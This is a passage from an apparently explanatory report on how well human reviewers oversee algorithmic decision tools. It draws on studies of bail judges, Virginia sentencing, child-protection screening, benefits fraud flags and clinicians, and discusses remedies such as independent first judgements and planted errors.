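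Yet this weak influence changed who got the job or the loan. Without AI, the professionals favoured women. With the fair version of the AI, that preference disappeared, and with the generic version, they discriminated against women. The generic version also led them to discriminate against Italians, and the fair version did not remove bias by nationality.

The professionals' own preferences also influenced their decisions, by about the same amount with either version of the AI as without it. This does not support the idea that people follow advice only when it suits them. The advice and the preferences each seem to have influenced the decision a little, so an applicant favoured by both did best. When reviewers add their own preferences to its advice, even a fair AI can lead to unfair decisions. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) concludes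 that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

A later American experiment found that people followed AI much more closely. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues had 528 people choose candidates to interview for 16 jobs, from nurse practitioner to housekeeper. In each of four rounds, participants had four minutes to read five CVs and choose three people. The candidates were white, Black, Asian and Hispanic men with about equal qualifications, and their names and club memberships indicated their race. Without AI, or with neutral recommendations, participants chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates. When the recommendations favoured one group, participants favoured it too, up to 90% of the time.

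Participants followed the AI's recommendations even when these went against common stereotypes, for example by preferring non-white men for well-paid jobs. Participants' own beliefs about race and status, whether stated or revealed in a test of unconscious associations, did not seem to affect how far they followed the AI, so people could pass on the system's prejudice without sharing it. Some participants who thought its recommendations were poor still followed them.

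The design made following the AI unusually easy to justify. The candidates were equally good, so no individual choice was wrong, and a recommendation was a convenient way to break the tie. The European professionals, by contrast, had money at stake and compared applicants who differed in education, income and interview score. But ties are common in real hiring, and a recruiter who sees five CVs at a time cannot tell whether the system has favoured white men in the other 500 cases unless someone counts the results across all of them.

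### Explanations that persuade

An explanation of the system's advice can help a reviewer spot mistakes. If a claimant was flagged for having two addresses but has only moved house, a caseworker who sees that reason can clear her. *Trusting the Tool* notes that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the output is easy compared with doing the whole task unaided, but can increase it in other cases.

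In Chen and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4 gave written reasons for its verdict on some of the tasks. When the verdict was wrong, the tutors' error rate rose from 66% with the verdict alone to 75% with reasons, and the volunteers' from 76% to 80%. When the verdict was right, the reasons made both groups more likely to agree with it. The two effects roughly cancelled out, and overall accuracy did not improve significantly. Participants also took longer when given reasons, and the tutors' average time per answer rose from about 6 to 10 seconds. They seem to have read the reasons and found them convincing, whether or not the verdict was right.

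Reasons like these describe how the system reached its answer but add no evidence about the case. A system can explain just as fluently why some praise was effective when it wasn't. The same goes for agreement between parts of a system. In some versions of the car-price experiment, participants could see that an assessment based on photographs and another based on the car's specifications had reached the same conclusion. The researchers had arranged the cases so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not the two assessments agreed. Participants who saw the agreement still took it as confirmation. They accepted more of the right advice than participants who couldn't see it (80% against 71%) but caught fewer of the errors (25% against 37.5%). When participants could see that the assessments disagreed, they behaved just as they did when the disagreement was hidden.

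Both assessments came from the same AI model, so they could easily share a mistake. A benefits agency would create a similar impression if it showed caseworkers a fraud score and a separate "risk category" that the software had calculated from the same data.

### Results across 106 experiments

Because a single experiment can be unrepresentative, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone, and people with the AI's help. To compare results across such different tasks, the paper expressed each difference in performance in standard deviations, which measure how much results typically vary.

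People performed 0.64 standard deviations better with AI than without it, but people and AI together performed 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. This gap was 0.27 on tasks where people had to choose between set options, as most reviewers do. Including an explanation or a confidence level with the AI's output made no significant difference on average.

The result depended heavily on whether the person or the AI was better alone. Where the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 standard deviations compared with the AI alone. Where people were better, the combination outperformed people alone by 0.46 standard deviations. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an earlier series of experiments that used the same design for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together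 69%. In identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI again 73%, and the two together 90%.

Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves and when to trust the AI. If so, a reviewer adds most on tasks she could do better than the software. That is a problem for the usual plan, in which an agency buys software because it outperforms the staff and then asks the staff to check it.

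These experiments are older than most of the AI now in use, and their participants had little chance to learn. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the analysis. In a typical experiment, people made 30 decisions in a single session, with no practice and no feedback on whether they were right. Only ten of the papers included conditions in which participants learned the correct answers.

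When people learned the right answers, a person and an AI together tended to do slightly better than the better of them alone, though the estimate was too uncertain to rule out a loss. The contrast was sharper when the AI explained its advice, with a loss of 0.31 standard deviations when people did not learn the right answers and an uncertain gain of 0.30 when they did. No experiment randomly assigned people to learn the answers or not, so other differences between the studies could be responsible. Still, it is plausible that people need to see some explanations turn out wrong before they stop finding all of them convincing.

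### What laboratory tasks leave out

Most of what researchers know about human oversight comes from controlled studies of artificial checking tasks, according to Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. They interviewed 17 software developers who supervise AI agents, which plan and carry out work by themselves. Besides checking finished output, the developers restricted what an agent could do before it started, planned the work with it and watched it as it went along. An experiment that measures only the final check would miss the earlier oversight. The developers also settled for efficient rather than perfect oversight, for instance by treating code as correct if it passed its tests.

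The most important thing these experiments leave out is probably outside information. The participants who predicted test results could not telephone the pupil's teacher, and those who judged car prices could not take a test drive, but a caseworker can ask for a payslip. When the Joint Research Centre interviewed 13 of the hiring and lending professionals afterwards, they similarly thought they contributed by judging an applicant's particular situation and qualities that are hard to quantify. Laboratory results may therefore underestimate reviewers who have the time and authority to investigate, but they are a fair guide to those who only reread what is on the screen.

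Experiments may also make reviewers look more alert than they would be at work. Researchers need errors to study, so they include many. The advice was wrong for 20% of the tutoring questions, 25% of the car prices, and half of the cases in the trial of physicians trained in AI literacy. At those rates, participants soon have reason to be suspicious. A session of about an hour also cannot show how six months of nearly perfect advice affects a reviewer's attention, or how five years of it affects their skills.

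The missing feedback, however, is often realistic. A bank never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid the loan, and an employer never finds out how a rejected candidate would have worked out. The professionals in the European study complained that they did not find out whether decisions made with AI had been right.

Participants in an experiment also have no boss. In interviews, the same professionals said they saw themselves as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. Spatola argues that targets, lack of time and approval from superiors can make it rational for officials to rely on a system. Expecting to answer for every decision might also make people more careful, but much depends on which mistakes they expect to answer for.

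Suppose a caseworker at the benefits agency knows that about 75% of the fraud flags are false. If she confirms a false flag, the claimant may complain, but she can say that she followed the system. If she clears a fraudulent claimant and an auditor finds out, she has to explain why she overruled the software. She might reasonably fear the second outcome five times as much as the first. She then protects herself best by confirming any flag unless she is more than 83% sure it is false, so she would confirm every ordinary flag even though she knows that most of them are wrong.

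## What human review has achieved in courts, welfare offices and hospitals

A caseworker who confirms every flag to protect herself leaves the same record, with no overrides, as one who investigates every flag and finds that the software was right each time. To tell them apart, researchers have to find out what happened to the people whose cases the caseworkers decided. A few studies of courts and child-protection offices have done this, with very different results.

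### Why an override rate proves little

Two reviewers with the same override rate can have opposite effects on accuracy. Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong, and each reviewer overrides 50, a rate of 5%. If the first reviewer overrides all the wrong recommendations, every decision is now right. If the second picks 50 files at random, she will correct two or three errors and spoil 47 or 48 right decisions, leaving about 95 wrong ones.

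Prison staff in Catalonia depart from the RisCanvi risk assessment in 3.2% of cases. That rate is sensible if the tool is wrong about 3% of the time, but if it is wrong 20% of the time, staff are accepting most of its errors.

A high override rate is just as ambiguous as a low one. A judge who overrides a bail tool in one case out of five may know something about those defendants that the tool leaves out. She may agree with the tool about who is risky but want to release more people than its designers did. Or she may be adding mistakes of her own.

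To distinguish these possibilities, a study has to record the system's recommendation, the official's decision and what happened afterwards, and compare the results with some alternative. Comparing officials who see the tool's output with officials who don't shows whether the tool improves results, while comparing officials who use the tool with the tool alone shows whether the officials do. Experiments on real cases can usually make only the first comparison, because researchers can rarely let software decide by itself whether to jail someone. Claims about the second comparison therefore rest more on calculation.

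### Outcomes that nobody observes

If a judge jails a defendant whom the software recommended releasing, nobody can know whether he would have missed his court date, and so whether the judge or the software was right. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, and it also affects banks and child-protection offices.

Leaving out jailed defendants would distort the results. If a judge is good at spotting risky defendants, those she releases will be safer than those with the same score whom she jails, and the software will look better than it is. Guessing how the jailed defendants would have behaved doesn't help much either. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) assumed first that none of the jailed defendants in their data would have caused trouble, and then that all of them would have. The share of judges who did worse than the software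 ranged from 0% to 98%, depending on the assumption.

Angelova and colleagues estimated what share of defendants would get into trouble if the court released everybody. The court assigns defendants to judges almost at random, so the judges see similar defendants, but some judges release nearly everyone. Those judges' records give a good idea of how defendants behave when hardly any are in jail. The researchers plotted each judge's release rate against the share of released defendants who got into trouble, then extended the line to a release rate of 100%. They repeated this for defendants below each risk score to estimate roughly how the software would have done by itself.

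Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, used a different method, which requires an experiment. A judge sees the software's recommendation in a random half of her cases. Suppose each half contains 1,000 defendants. Because the split is random, both halves should contain about the same number of people who would stay out of trouble if released without bail. Nobody knows that number, but it cancels out when the halves are compared. If the judge releases 600 such people without bail when she doesn't see the recommendation and only 580 when she sees it, she must have imposed needless bail on about 20 more people when she saw it.

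This method gives a firm answer about how the judge performs with and without the tool. It gives only a range for the tool alone, because when the judge detains a defendant whom the tool would have released, nobody observes what would have happened after release.

### Bail judges who did worse than the software

Angelova and colleagues studied 37,855 bail cases handled by 62 judges in a large, unnamed US mid-Atlantic city from October 2016 to March 2020. By law, bail judges there may consider only the risk that a defendant will miss a court date or be arrested again before the case ends. The researchers call either outcome misconduct. Because the judges are all supposed to pursue the same goal, they are unusually easy to evaluate.

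The software added up points for factors such as age at first arrest and number of earlier convictions. It gave each defendant two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest. It recommended detaining anyone who scored 6 for the risk of a new arrest, which was about 16% of defendants.

Judges overrode 18% of the recommendations overall, including 12% of those to release and 54% of those to detain. To find out whether these overrides helped, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the software at that judge's own release rate. For a judge who released 80% of her defendants, they asked how much misconduct there would have been if she had instead released the 80% with the lowest risk scores. A judge does worse in this comparison if she picks the wrong people to release, but not if she is simply more lenient than the software's designers.

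About 90% of the judges did worse than the software. Around 69% did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random, although that figure has a wide margin of error. On average, the judges' choices raised the misconduct rate among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Angelova and colleagues calculate that following the software at the same release rates would have prevented about 300 offences a year.

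Another of their estimates suggests that the judges sorted defendants badly. The court released 83% of defendants, and 15.9% of those released committed misconduct. If it had released everyone, the rate would have been about 14.7%. For every 1,000 defendants, releasing the 170 who were jailed would have raised the number of misconduct cases from 132 to about 147. That is a rate of about 9% among those 170, so as a group they seem to have been safer than the people the judges released, whereas a court that jails people for being dangerous should see the opposite. The 9% is a rough figure, because the 14.7% could be off by two points either way.

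The judges reviewed cases under poor conditions. They generally decided from a written report before the hearing. At the hearing, the defendant appeared by video link for less than five minutes, the prosecutor was almost never present, and the judge typically asked the defendant no questions. Since most overrides were based on a file, they are weaker evidence about reviewers who can phone an employer or question a witness.

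Judges might also have cared more about some kinds of misconduct than others. A judge who tries to prevent violence but not missed court dates could look incompetent in a count that treats both alike. Angelova and colleagues checked for this by counting only violent offences, and then weighting each offence by its cost to society. With the weighting, 91% of the judges did worse than the software.

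### The judges who did better

The remaining 10% of judges did better than the software, and their advantage does not appear to be luck. When Angelova and colleagues split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half, performance in one half predicted performance in the other, with a correlation of 0.64 after allowing for statistical noise.

The better judges overrode the software about as often as the others, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. Experience, sex, race, party, a law degree and a past as a prosecutor made no clear difference. Only police work did, with former police officers about 25 percentage points less likely to be among the better judges. An agency that wanted to find its best reviewers would have to look at their results rather than their override rates or CVs.

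The better judges apparently differed from the others in how they used information that the software ignored. For example, the written report mentioned whether a defendant was homeless and whether a court officer had noted signs of mental illness or a threat to a witness. Angelova and colleagues built a second model that imitated each judge's decisions using only the facts available to the software. The better judges outperformed the model of their own decisions, so the extra information was helping them. The weaker judges did worse than theirs, so they would have made better decisions if they had applied their own habits consistently to the software's facts and ignored everything else.

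The weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicted little, and too little to the warnings in the report, which predicted more. After a hearing about a different defendant who had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, they also became much more likely to jail people with low risk scores. In a survey, they said they placed more importance than the better judges did on demographic factors such as race when setting money bail, and less on mental health, drug use and whether the defendant could afford to pay.

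These contrasts are less certain than the overall result. The estimates for individual judges are noisy, so the researchers had to count a judge as "high-skill" if there was more than a one-in-ten chance that she outperformed the software. That group must include some judges who did not outperform it. Still, the better judges tended to produce smaller gaps in release rates between white and non-white defendants who posed the same risk. This is evidence against the idea that the weaker judges were giving up accuracy for fairness.

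### A judge who did better than the software

Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed an experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, that suggests the opposite. Soon after an arrest there, a judge decides whether to require cash bail or release the person on a signature. The county was trying out the Public Safety Assessment, a tool that scores the risk that the person will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. Its formula combines the scores with other information, such as the county's resources, and recommends bail or release. The interim data cover 1,891 first arrests, and the judge saw the recommendation in a randomly chosen half of them.

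When the judge decided without seeing the recommendation, her decision differed from it in slightly more than 30% of cases. When she saw it, she agreed with it 5.6 percentage points more often, but the share of wrong decisions did not change significantly. A decision was wrong if it imposed bail on somebody who would not have committed a new crime if released, or released somebody who then committed one.

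The software alone would have required needless bail considerably more often than the judge. This held for non-white arrestees and for men, and the software also had a higher overall error rate than the judge for non-white arrestees. The data favour the judge overall if needless bail is considered at least 1.78 times as bad as a release followed by a new crime. Below that ratio, they do not settle the question. Ben-Michael and colleagues found no weighting of the two mistakes at which the software was clearly better.

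The researchers also had Llama 3, a language model Meta released in 2024, decide the same cases from the same few facts about each arrestee. It too required needless bail much more often than the judge did. Newer models might do better, but they would still have only those few facts.

These studies can both be right about judges because they measured different things. Angelova and colleagues let the software release as many people as each judge did, so they compared only how well each picked out risky defendants. Ben-Michael and colleagues took the Dane County recommendations as they stood, and these were stricter than the judge's own decisions. A tool can rank defendants well and still do worse than the judge in that comparison if its threshold is too low. In that case, the judge was correcting a threshold that the county could have changed for everyone at once.

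The Dane County data also cover only one judge, who could have been as good as the best tenth of judges in the other city. The results come from about 40% of the cases enrolled in the trial, and the researchers present them as an illustration of their method, not as the trial's final findings.

The tool's recommendation may also have changed judges' decisions without giving them new information. Albright studied a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases and not in others. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40%. Albright suggests that the recommendation reduced the consequences of a mistake for the judge, who could share the blame if a released defendant committed a crime. The same fear of blame might lead a caseworker to confirm a fraud flag, but here following the recommendation helped the defendant.

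### Sentencing in Virginia

Judges in the bail studies were supposed only to predict misconduct. When sentencing, a judge may also consider how much punishment the defendant deserves, so an override can reflect a disagreement about justice as well as risk.

In the early 2000s Virginia added risk scores to its sentencing guidelines. For people convicted of non-violent offences, a low score led to a recommendation against jail or prison. For sex offenders, a high score permitted a longer sentence. Judges could ignore the guidance in both cases. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) examined the effects.

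Researchers first checked whether judges paid attention to the scores by comparing defendants just on either side of the cut-off for a recommendation to avoid jail. People whose scores differ by one point are much alike, so a sharp difference in their sentences probably comes from the recommendation. Non-violent offenders who just qualified were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up than those who just missed the cut-off, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. Yet judges followed fewer than half of these recommendations.

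Stevenson and Doleac estimated the overall effect by comparing defendants who were eligible for a score with those who were not, before and after the change. Judges gave more jail time to people with high scores and less to people with low scores, but total jail time for non-violent offenders stayed the same. They found no robust evidence that crime fell, as it should have if the scores had helped judges identify the people most likely to reoffend. Judges also seemed to use the scores less over time.

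Much of the explanation is how judges treated young defendants. The tool gave young people high scores because they reoffend more often, but judges continued to treat youth as a reason for mercy, as they long had. The tool still raised young defendants' chance of going to jail by 4 percentage points relative to older ones. If judges had followed every recommendation, the increase would have been 15 points, and young defendants' sentences would have grown by 53% relative to those of older defendants.

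It would be odd to call these overrides errors, because a judge who thinks a 19-year-old deserves a second chance is not wrong just because the 19-year-old is fairly likely to reoffend. But a legislature that adopted the tool to reduce crime did not get the result it wanted. Stevenson and Doleac conclude in the 2024 published version that strictly following the tool would have reduced incarceration overall but lengthened sentences for young people. A state ought to make that choice openly, but in Virginia individual judges made it on their own.

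Other overrides are harder to defend, because judges were more likely to be lenient to white defendants with high scores than to Black defendants with the same scores. Racial gaps in sentencing did not measurably grow statewide, but they did grow in the courts that responded most to the tool. Judges' power to override the tool therefore allowed both leniency for young defendants and unequal treatment by race, and the state's average override rate would not show either pattern.

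Stevenson and Doleac considered two other reasons why crime did not fall. One was that prison might make people more likely to reoffend, which would cancel out the benefit of locking up the riskiest, but they found that people who went to prison reoffended less for up to seven years after sentencing. The other was that the scores might have been poor predictors. This explanation has some support, because even the best model the researchers could build explained less than 3% of the variation in who reoffended, although it sorted many defendants into higher and lower risk.

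Sentences for sex offenders fell on average, even though the policy only allowed judges to increase them. One explanation Stevenson and Doleac offer, which resembles Albright's, is that a low risk score protected judges from blame if they were lenient. Judges told them that releasing someone who reoffends harms a judge far more than locking up someone who would not have reoffended.

### Child-protection workers and faulty scores

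The evidence on human review is more encouraging in child-protection offices. When a teacher or doctor reports that a child may be in danger, staff have minutes to decide whether to send an investigator. They know what the caller said and can look up the family's history, but they cannot visit every family.

Allegheny County in Pennsylvania gives its call screeners a risk score for each family. For a time, a glitch made the tool show some screeners the wrong score. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that the screeners' decisions moved closer to the tool's assessments after the county introduced it, so they were not ignoring it, but that they were less likely to follow a score when the glitch had distorted it. They could not see the error itself, but they could tell that the score did not fit what they knew about the family. Their decisions also produced much smaller racial and economic gaps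 than the software alone would have.

A screener could have good reason to doubt even a correctly calculated score. In *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024), the county's human services department explains that the first version of the tool predicted both whether someone would report the family again and whether the county would later remove the child from home. The county then dropped the prediction of new reports because a high score could reflect something other than serious abuse or neglect. A screener who disregarded such a score would have counted as overriding the tool, even though she might have been judging the family by a better measure than the one its designers chose.

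### A randomised trial in Colorado

Noticing wrong scores is useful, but it does not show that children are safer. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) tested whether children are safer when staff can see a risk score. Their trial covered 4,681 children in a large Colorado county between November 2020 and March 2022. Staff could see the score for only a random half of the families.

Each weekday morning, teams of about five social workers discussed the new reports. One person read out what the caller had said, others looked up the family's records, and somebody then opened the score. It ran from 1 to 20 and predicted whether the county would place the child in foster care within two years. The chance was below 0.5% for a child who scored 1 and 48% for a child who scored 20. The team then had to agree whether to investigate. Nobody had to use the score, but teams wrote it down in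 at least 73% of the cases where they could see it.

Grimon and Mills used statewide hospital records to find out how the children fared. This largely avoids the problem of missing outcomes, because a hospital records a broken arm whether or not a social worker has visited the family.

Children in families with a visible score had 21% fewer hospital admissions involving injuries. On a combined index of six kinds of hospital visit associated with abuse or neglect, harm fell by 0.05 standard deviations. Most of these children were never seriously harmed, which limits how far the average could fall. Even children who went into foster care during the trial, who were presumably among the worst treated, scored only 0.46 standard deviations above the others. The teams achieved this by changing which families they investigated, without investigating more of them.

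Children with high scores were no more likely to be investigated than before, so the teams were not simply doing what the score suggested. Notes from the meetings suggest that, with the score, the teams no longer had to piece together a family's past and talked more about whether something had changed. A family with a long record may need no visit if the new complaint is trivial, but may need one urgently if a new partner has moved in.

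This was probably possible because the team had just heard the new allegation, while the software summarised hundreds of facts about the family's past but took no account of the allegation. The county had also trained staff with examples of when the score should not decide the matter. State law requires an investigation after a first report of sexual abuse, even if the family has no history and the child's score is low.

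The trial's results on race were also reassuring. Without the score, the teams investigated Black children much more often than others, even after the researchers allowed for differences in risk. When the teams had the score, they investigated fewer of the Black children with low scores, and Grimon and Mills detected no resulting increase in harm. But only about 4% of the children in the trial were Black, so the researchers could easily have missed a modest increase.

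### How strong the Colorado evidence is

The harm index result only just reached the usual threshold for statistical significance. The researchers had specified the six kinds of hospital visit in advance, but not how they would combine them. Grimon and Mills reported a 29% reduction in injury admissions in an earlier version of their paper, and 21% in the current version. Several alternative checks support the finding, but another trial could well find a smaller effect.

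The trial also tested a narrower question than the paper's title suggests. It compared social workers who had the score with those who did not, so it shows that the software helped them. It had no group in which the software decided alone, which would have been unlawful and impractical. Grimon and Mills instead estimate that the teams with the score probably did better than the software would have done alone, both in protecting children and in treating groups equally. That estimate is plausible because the software had no information about the allegation.

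A second trial supports the Colorado result. In *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026) randomised 4,752 child referrals over 14 months in Northampton County, where supervisors received a risk score alongside the usual records. Later reports of maltreatment fell, and the researchers found no evidence that racial gaps had widened.

The supervisors in Northampton, however, used the score to place more of the highest-risk children in foster care and give them more services, whereas in Colorado children with high scores got no extra investigations. Fewer later reports are also weaker evidence that children are safer than fewer injuries would be. A child in foster care has left the home that people were reporting, so some of the decline could have happened even if the removals didn't help the children.

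A third study, by Fitzpatrick and colleagues, is inconclusive. Grimon and Mills report that a similar tool at another agency slightly shortened team discussions and changed some decisions about whom to investigate. The pandemic disrupted that trial, and it was too small to show whether children were better off.

The trials in Colorado and Northampton, which came out after Green's review of the research, are the best evidence against his general conclusion about human oversight. They do not refute his narrower point that governments should have evidence for a particular arrangement before relying on it, since the bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city also had a tool, a file and the final say.

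Several differences could explain why the social workers did better than those judges. The social workers had fresh information about each case, they had to persuade colleagues, and the software gave them a score but no recommendation. The judges received a recommendation and mostly decided alone from a written report. No study has varied these features one at a time, so nobody knows which matters most. Grimon and Mills found that the score reduced inequality between groups of children more when teams were larger, which is weak evidence that discussion helps.

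### Benefits offices

Results from benefits offices are harder to interpret because they rarely come from experiments. In the Michigan figures from Crootof and colleagues, 93% of fraud accusations were wrong without a person involved and 44% were wrong with one, which looks like strong support for human review.

If the two sets of accusations had been alike to begin with, 93 out of every 100 would have been false and 7 true. To reduce the false share to 44%, reviewers would have had to throw out about 87 of the 93 false accusations while keeping all 7 true ones. Reviewers in experiments do far worse than that. The cases people handled were probably different from the start, perhaps because staff dealt with more of the cases that had some real evidence. The reviewers may have helped a good deal, but the comparison cannot show how much.

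Even with a person involved, more than four in ten accusations were false, so human review was not enough to make an accusation trustworthy. Measuring how often reviewers overrode the program would not have exposed Robodebt's averaging error, because a reviewer who applied the same wrong rule would have reached the same result.

### Doctors and guidelines

Doctors have overridden rules for much longer than judges have overridden software. A clinical guideline resembles a simple algorithm because it recommends a treatment based on a few facts about the patient, and the doctor may depart from it. Angelova and colleagues summarise two studies of such departures that reach opposite conclusions.

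Abaluck and colleagues (2021) studied patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. If doctors depart from a guideline because they recognise the patients for whom it is wrong, those patients should respond differently to treatment. In most cases the researchers found no such difference, and many doctors did no better than if they had chosen those patients at random. The findings for bail judges were very similar.

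Finkelstein and colleagues (2022) found that doctors and their close relatives were less likely than other patients to follow guidelines on medication. They have strong reasons to get the decision right and access to medical knowledge. They may know when a guideline does not fit their case, or they may be overconfident, and the difference in behaviour does not show which explanation is correct.

Agarwal and colleagues (2023) gave professional radiologists, the doctors who interpret scans, an algorithm's predictions. On average, the predictions did not make a correct decision more likely unless the radiologists also received contextual information about the patient. The study used old cases, so no patient's treatment was at stake, but the result fits the pattern in child protection that a person adds most when she knows something about the case that the software does not.

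Outside medicine, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) found that managers who often overrode a hiring test's recommendations hired worse employees. Those managers presumably believed they saw something in the candidates that the test had missed, as did most of the bail judges. A reviewer who never learns how her overrides turned out cannot discover that she is wrong.

### Override rates and outcomes compared

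The table covers the studies that measured what happened to people after officials had used a tool. The third column, which shows how often officials departed from the tool's recommendation, matters less than one might expect. The rate is highest in Virginia, where many overrides reflected a different idea of justice. In the two child-protection trials, staff received only a score, so there was no recommendation to override. The last column mixes two comparisons, and only the first row compares officials against the software working alone.

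| Setting | Design | Override rate | Effect on outcomes | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bail, mid-Atlantic US city | 62 judges who received cases almost at random, 2016–2020 | 18% | Misconduct 2.4 percentage points higher than with the software alone at the same release rates | Angelova and colleagues |
| Bail, Dane County | Recommendation shown in a random half of 1,891 cases | About 25% when the judge saw the recommendation | No significant change in wrong decisions compared with the judge alone | Ben-Michael and colleagues |
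| Sentencing, Virginia | Eligible and ineligible defendants before and after the early 2000s | More than half of recommendations to avoid jail | No detectable fall in reoffending or incarceration for non-violent offenders compared with judges without scores | Stevenson and Doleac |
| Child protection, Colorado | Score shown for a random half of families, 4,681 children, 2020–2022 | None, as staff saw only a score | 21% fewer injury admissions than without the score | Grimon and Mills |
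| Child protection, Northampton County | Randomised access to a score, 4,752 referrals | None, as supervisors saw only a score | Fewer later reports of maltreatment than without the score | Baron and colleagues |

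## How to make human review work, and what could replace it

The Colorado social workers and the mid-Atlantic bail judges both had the final say, but the social workers used it much better. An agency that wants good reviewers therefore has to give them more than authority. It can change what they know, how much time they have and what happens to them when they disagree with the software. But even under the best conditions, reviewers who look at one case at a time can't see some failures.

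### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, assume that the main purpose of oversight is to reduce risk, and ask what a person needs in order to do that. They argue that a reviewer is effective only if she meets four conditions:

- causal power: she can change the system or its effects in a way that matters
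- epistemic access: she knows enough about the situation to recognise a risk, and knows something she can do about it
- self-control: she can choose that action and carry it out
- fitting intentions: she wants to reduce the risk

The power a human overseer needs depends on the system. Someone who works beside a factory robot may need a working stop button, while a member of a university admissions committee may only need to be able to disregard the software's recommendation and report problems to the supplier. The overseer also needs enough knowledge for the task, though it doesn't have to be perfect. Her self-control can fail through no fault of her own, for example if the work is so dull that any normal person's mind would wander.

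According to Sterz and colleagues, anyone who meets the first three conditions is also morally responsible for what happens. A reviewer in a moral crumple zone, who takes the blame without having had control, is therefore both ineffective and unfairly treated. People seem to sense this. In the experiment *Don't blame me* (2026), participants who oversaw a drone without a meaningful choice felt they knew less and had contributed less to its crash than participants who had such a choice.

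The conditions are a good checklist for designing a reviewer's job, but it is hard to tell from the outside whether the reviewer meets them. The weaker bail judges presumably wanted to decide well, but they and the court could have found out that the judges lacked epistemic access only by studying what happened to the defendants.

### Mistaken assumptions about reviewers

In its 2025 paper, the EDPS lists assumptions that organisations make about human oversight and gives cases in which those assumptions were wrong.

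| Assumption | What happened |
|---|---|
| Reviewers have authority | In 2020 the UK exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm that gave about 40% of students lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Its external advisory group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm. |
| Reviewers know what to do | Judges and police in the Basque Country often lacked the training to interpret a tool that scores the risk of severe violence by a partner. |
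| Explanations help reviewers | In a 2021 experiment, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for patients described on paper. Wrong advice with a simple explanation made their choices less accurate. |
| Reviewers make up for a weak system | IBM's Watson for Oncology recommended some unsafe cancer treatments, and many doctors lacked the time or knowledge to challenge it. |

These cases show how oversight can fail, but not how often it does. The EDPS also warns against assuming that software will pass difficult cases to a person. A program can calculate that a result is very uncertain and still issue a decision, unless its designers have programmed it to refer such cases to a person.

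The EDPS recommends measures ranging from stable contracts for reviewers to regular outside audits. Several change how a reviewer handles individual cases, and an agency could test these before relying on them.

### Judging the case before seeing the score

If a caseworker writes down her own view of a claim before she sees the fraud score, the score cannot influence that view. The agency also gets a record of where she and the software disagreed, and can later check which of them was right.

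In the ScreenTrustCAD breast-screening study, described in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, two radiologists read each set of images without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score was high enough, the images went to a meeting for discussion even if neither radiologist had noticed anything. This worked better than conventional reading, but the benefit may have come from adding a third reader rather than from keeping the readers independent.

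Evidence also suggests that having reviewers judge a case before they see the AI's output may not help much by itself. In one version of a radiology experiment reported in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had radiologists assess each case first without AI and then with it. They found no sign that the order of assessments affected the quality of diagnoses, though they were not testing judging first as a remedy. A radiologist who has recorded the right answer can still abandon it when the software disagrees.

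To guard against that, an agency could record both the caseworker's first view and the software's answer, and give the file to a colleague whenever they differ. The EDPS calls this the four-eyes principle and notes that the two people can work one after the other or independently. Independent judgements are better here, because a colleague who sees the first decision may anchor on it. Banks (2026) gives another reason to bring in colleagues, arguing in *Humans-around-the-loop* that professionals develop the expertise to oversee AI by working with each other, and that AI may discourage them from asking for advice because its output looks so certain.

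The main drawback is the time it takes, because the caseworker has to assess every claim from scratch, which is the work the agency had hoped to avoid. The second opinions take more time. With the fraud tool from the earlier example, a caseworker who is right four times in five would disagree with 424 of the 650 flags. Even if the tool were right 98% of the time, she would disagree with it in 212 of every 1,000 cases.

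### Planting known errors

An agency can plant mistakes in the cases its reviewers check to test whether they notice them. Security staff who X-ray bags already work with Threat Image Projection, which inserts realistic images of fictional threats at unpredictable moments. The software then tells the screener whether she caught the threat. This keeps her alert and gives her feedback that most reviewers never get.

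A benefits agency could do the same with invented claims that its software appears to have flagged wrongly. It would also have to include invented claims with correct flags, because otherwise a caseworker who rejected every flag would get a perfect score.

Measuring individual reviewers takes many files with planted errors. If a caseworker catches 14 of 20 planted errors, her measured rate is 70%, but her true rate could plausibly be from 46% to 88%. If she catches 70 of 100, the range narrows to between 60% and 79%. At ten minutes a file, those 100 files would take her about 17 hours, so a small agency might do better to measure its team as a whole.

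Planted errors can also change the behaviour they are supposed to measure. If they raise the share of wrong recommendations from 2% to 10%, reviewers have good reason to become more suspicious and may override more correct recommendations. And agencies can only plant mistakes they have thought of. Nobody at the Australian department would have planted an averaged income as an error, because averaging was the official method.

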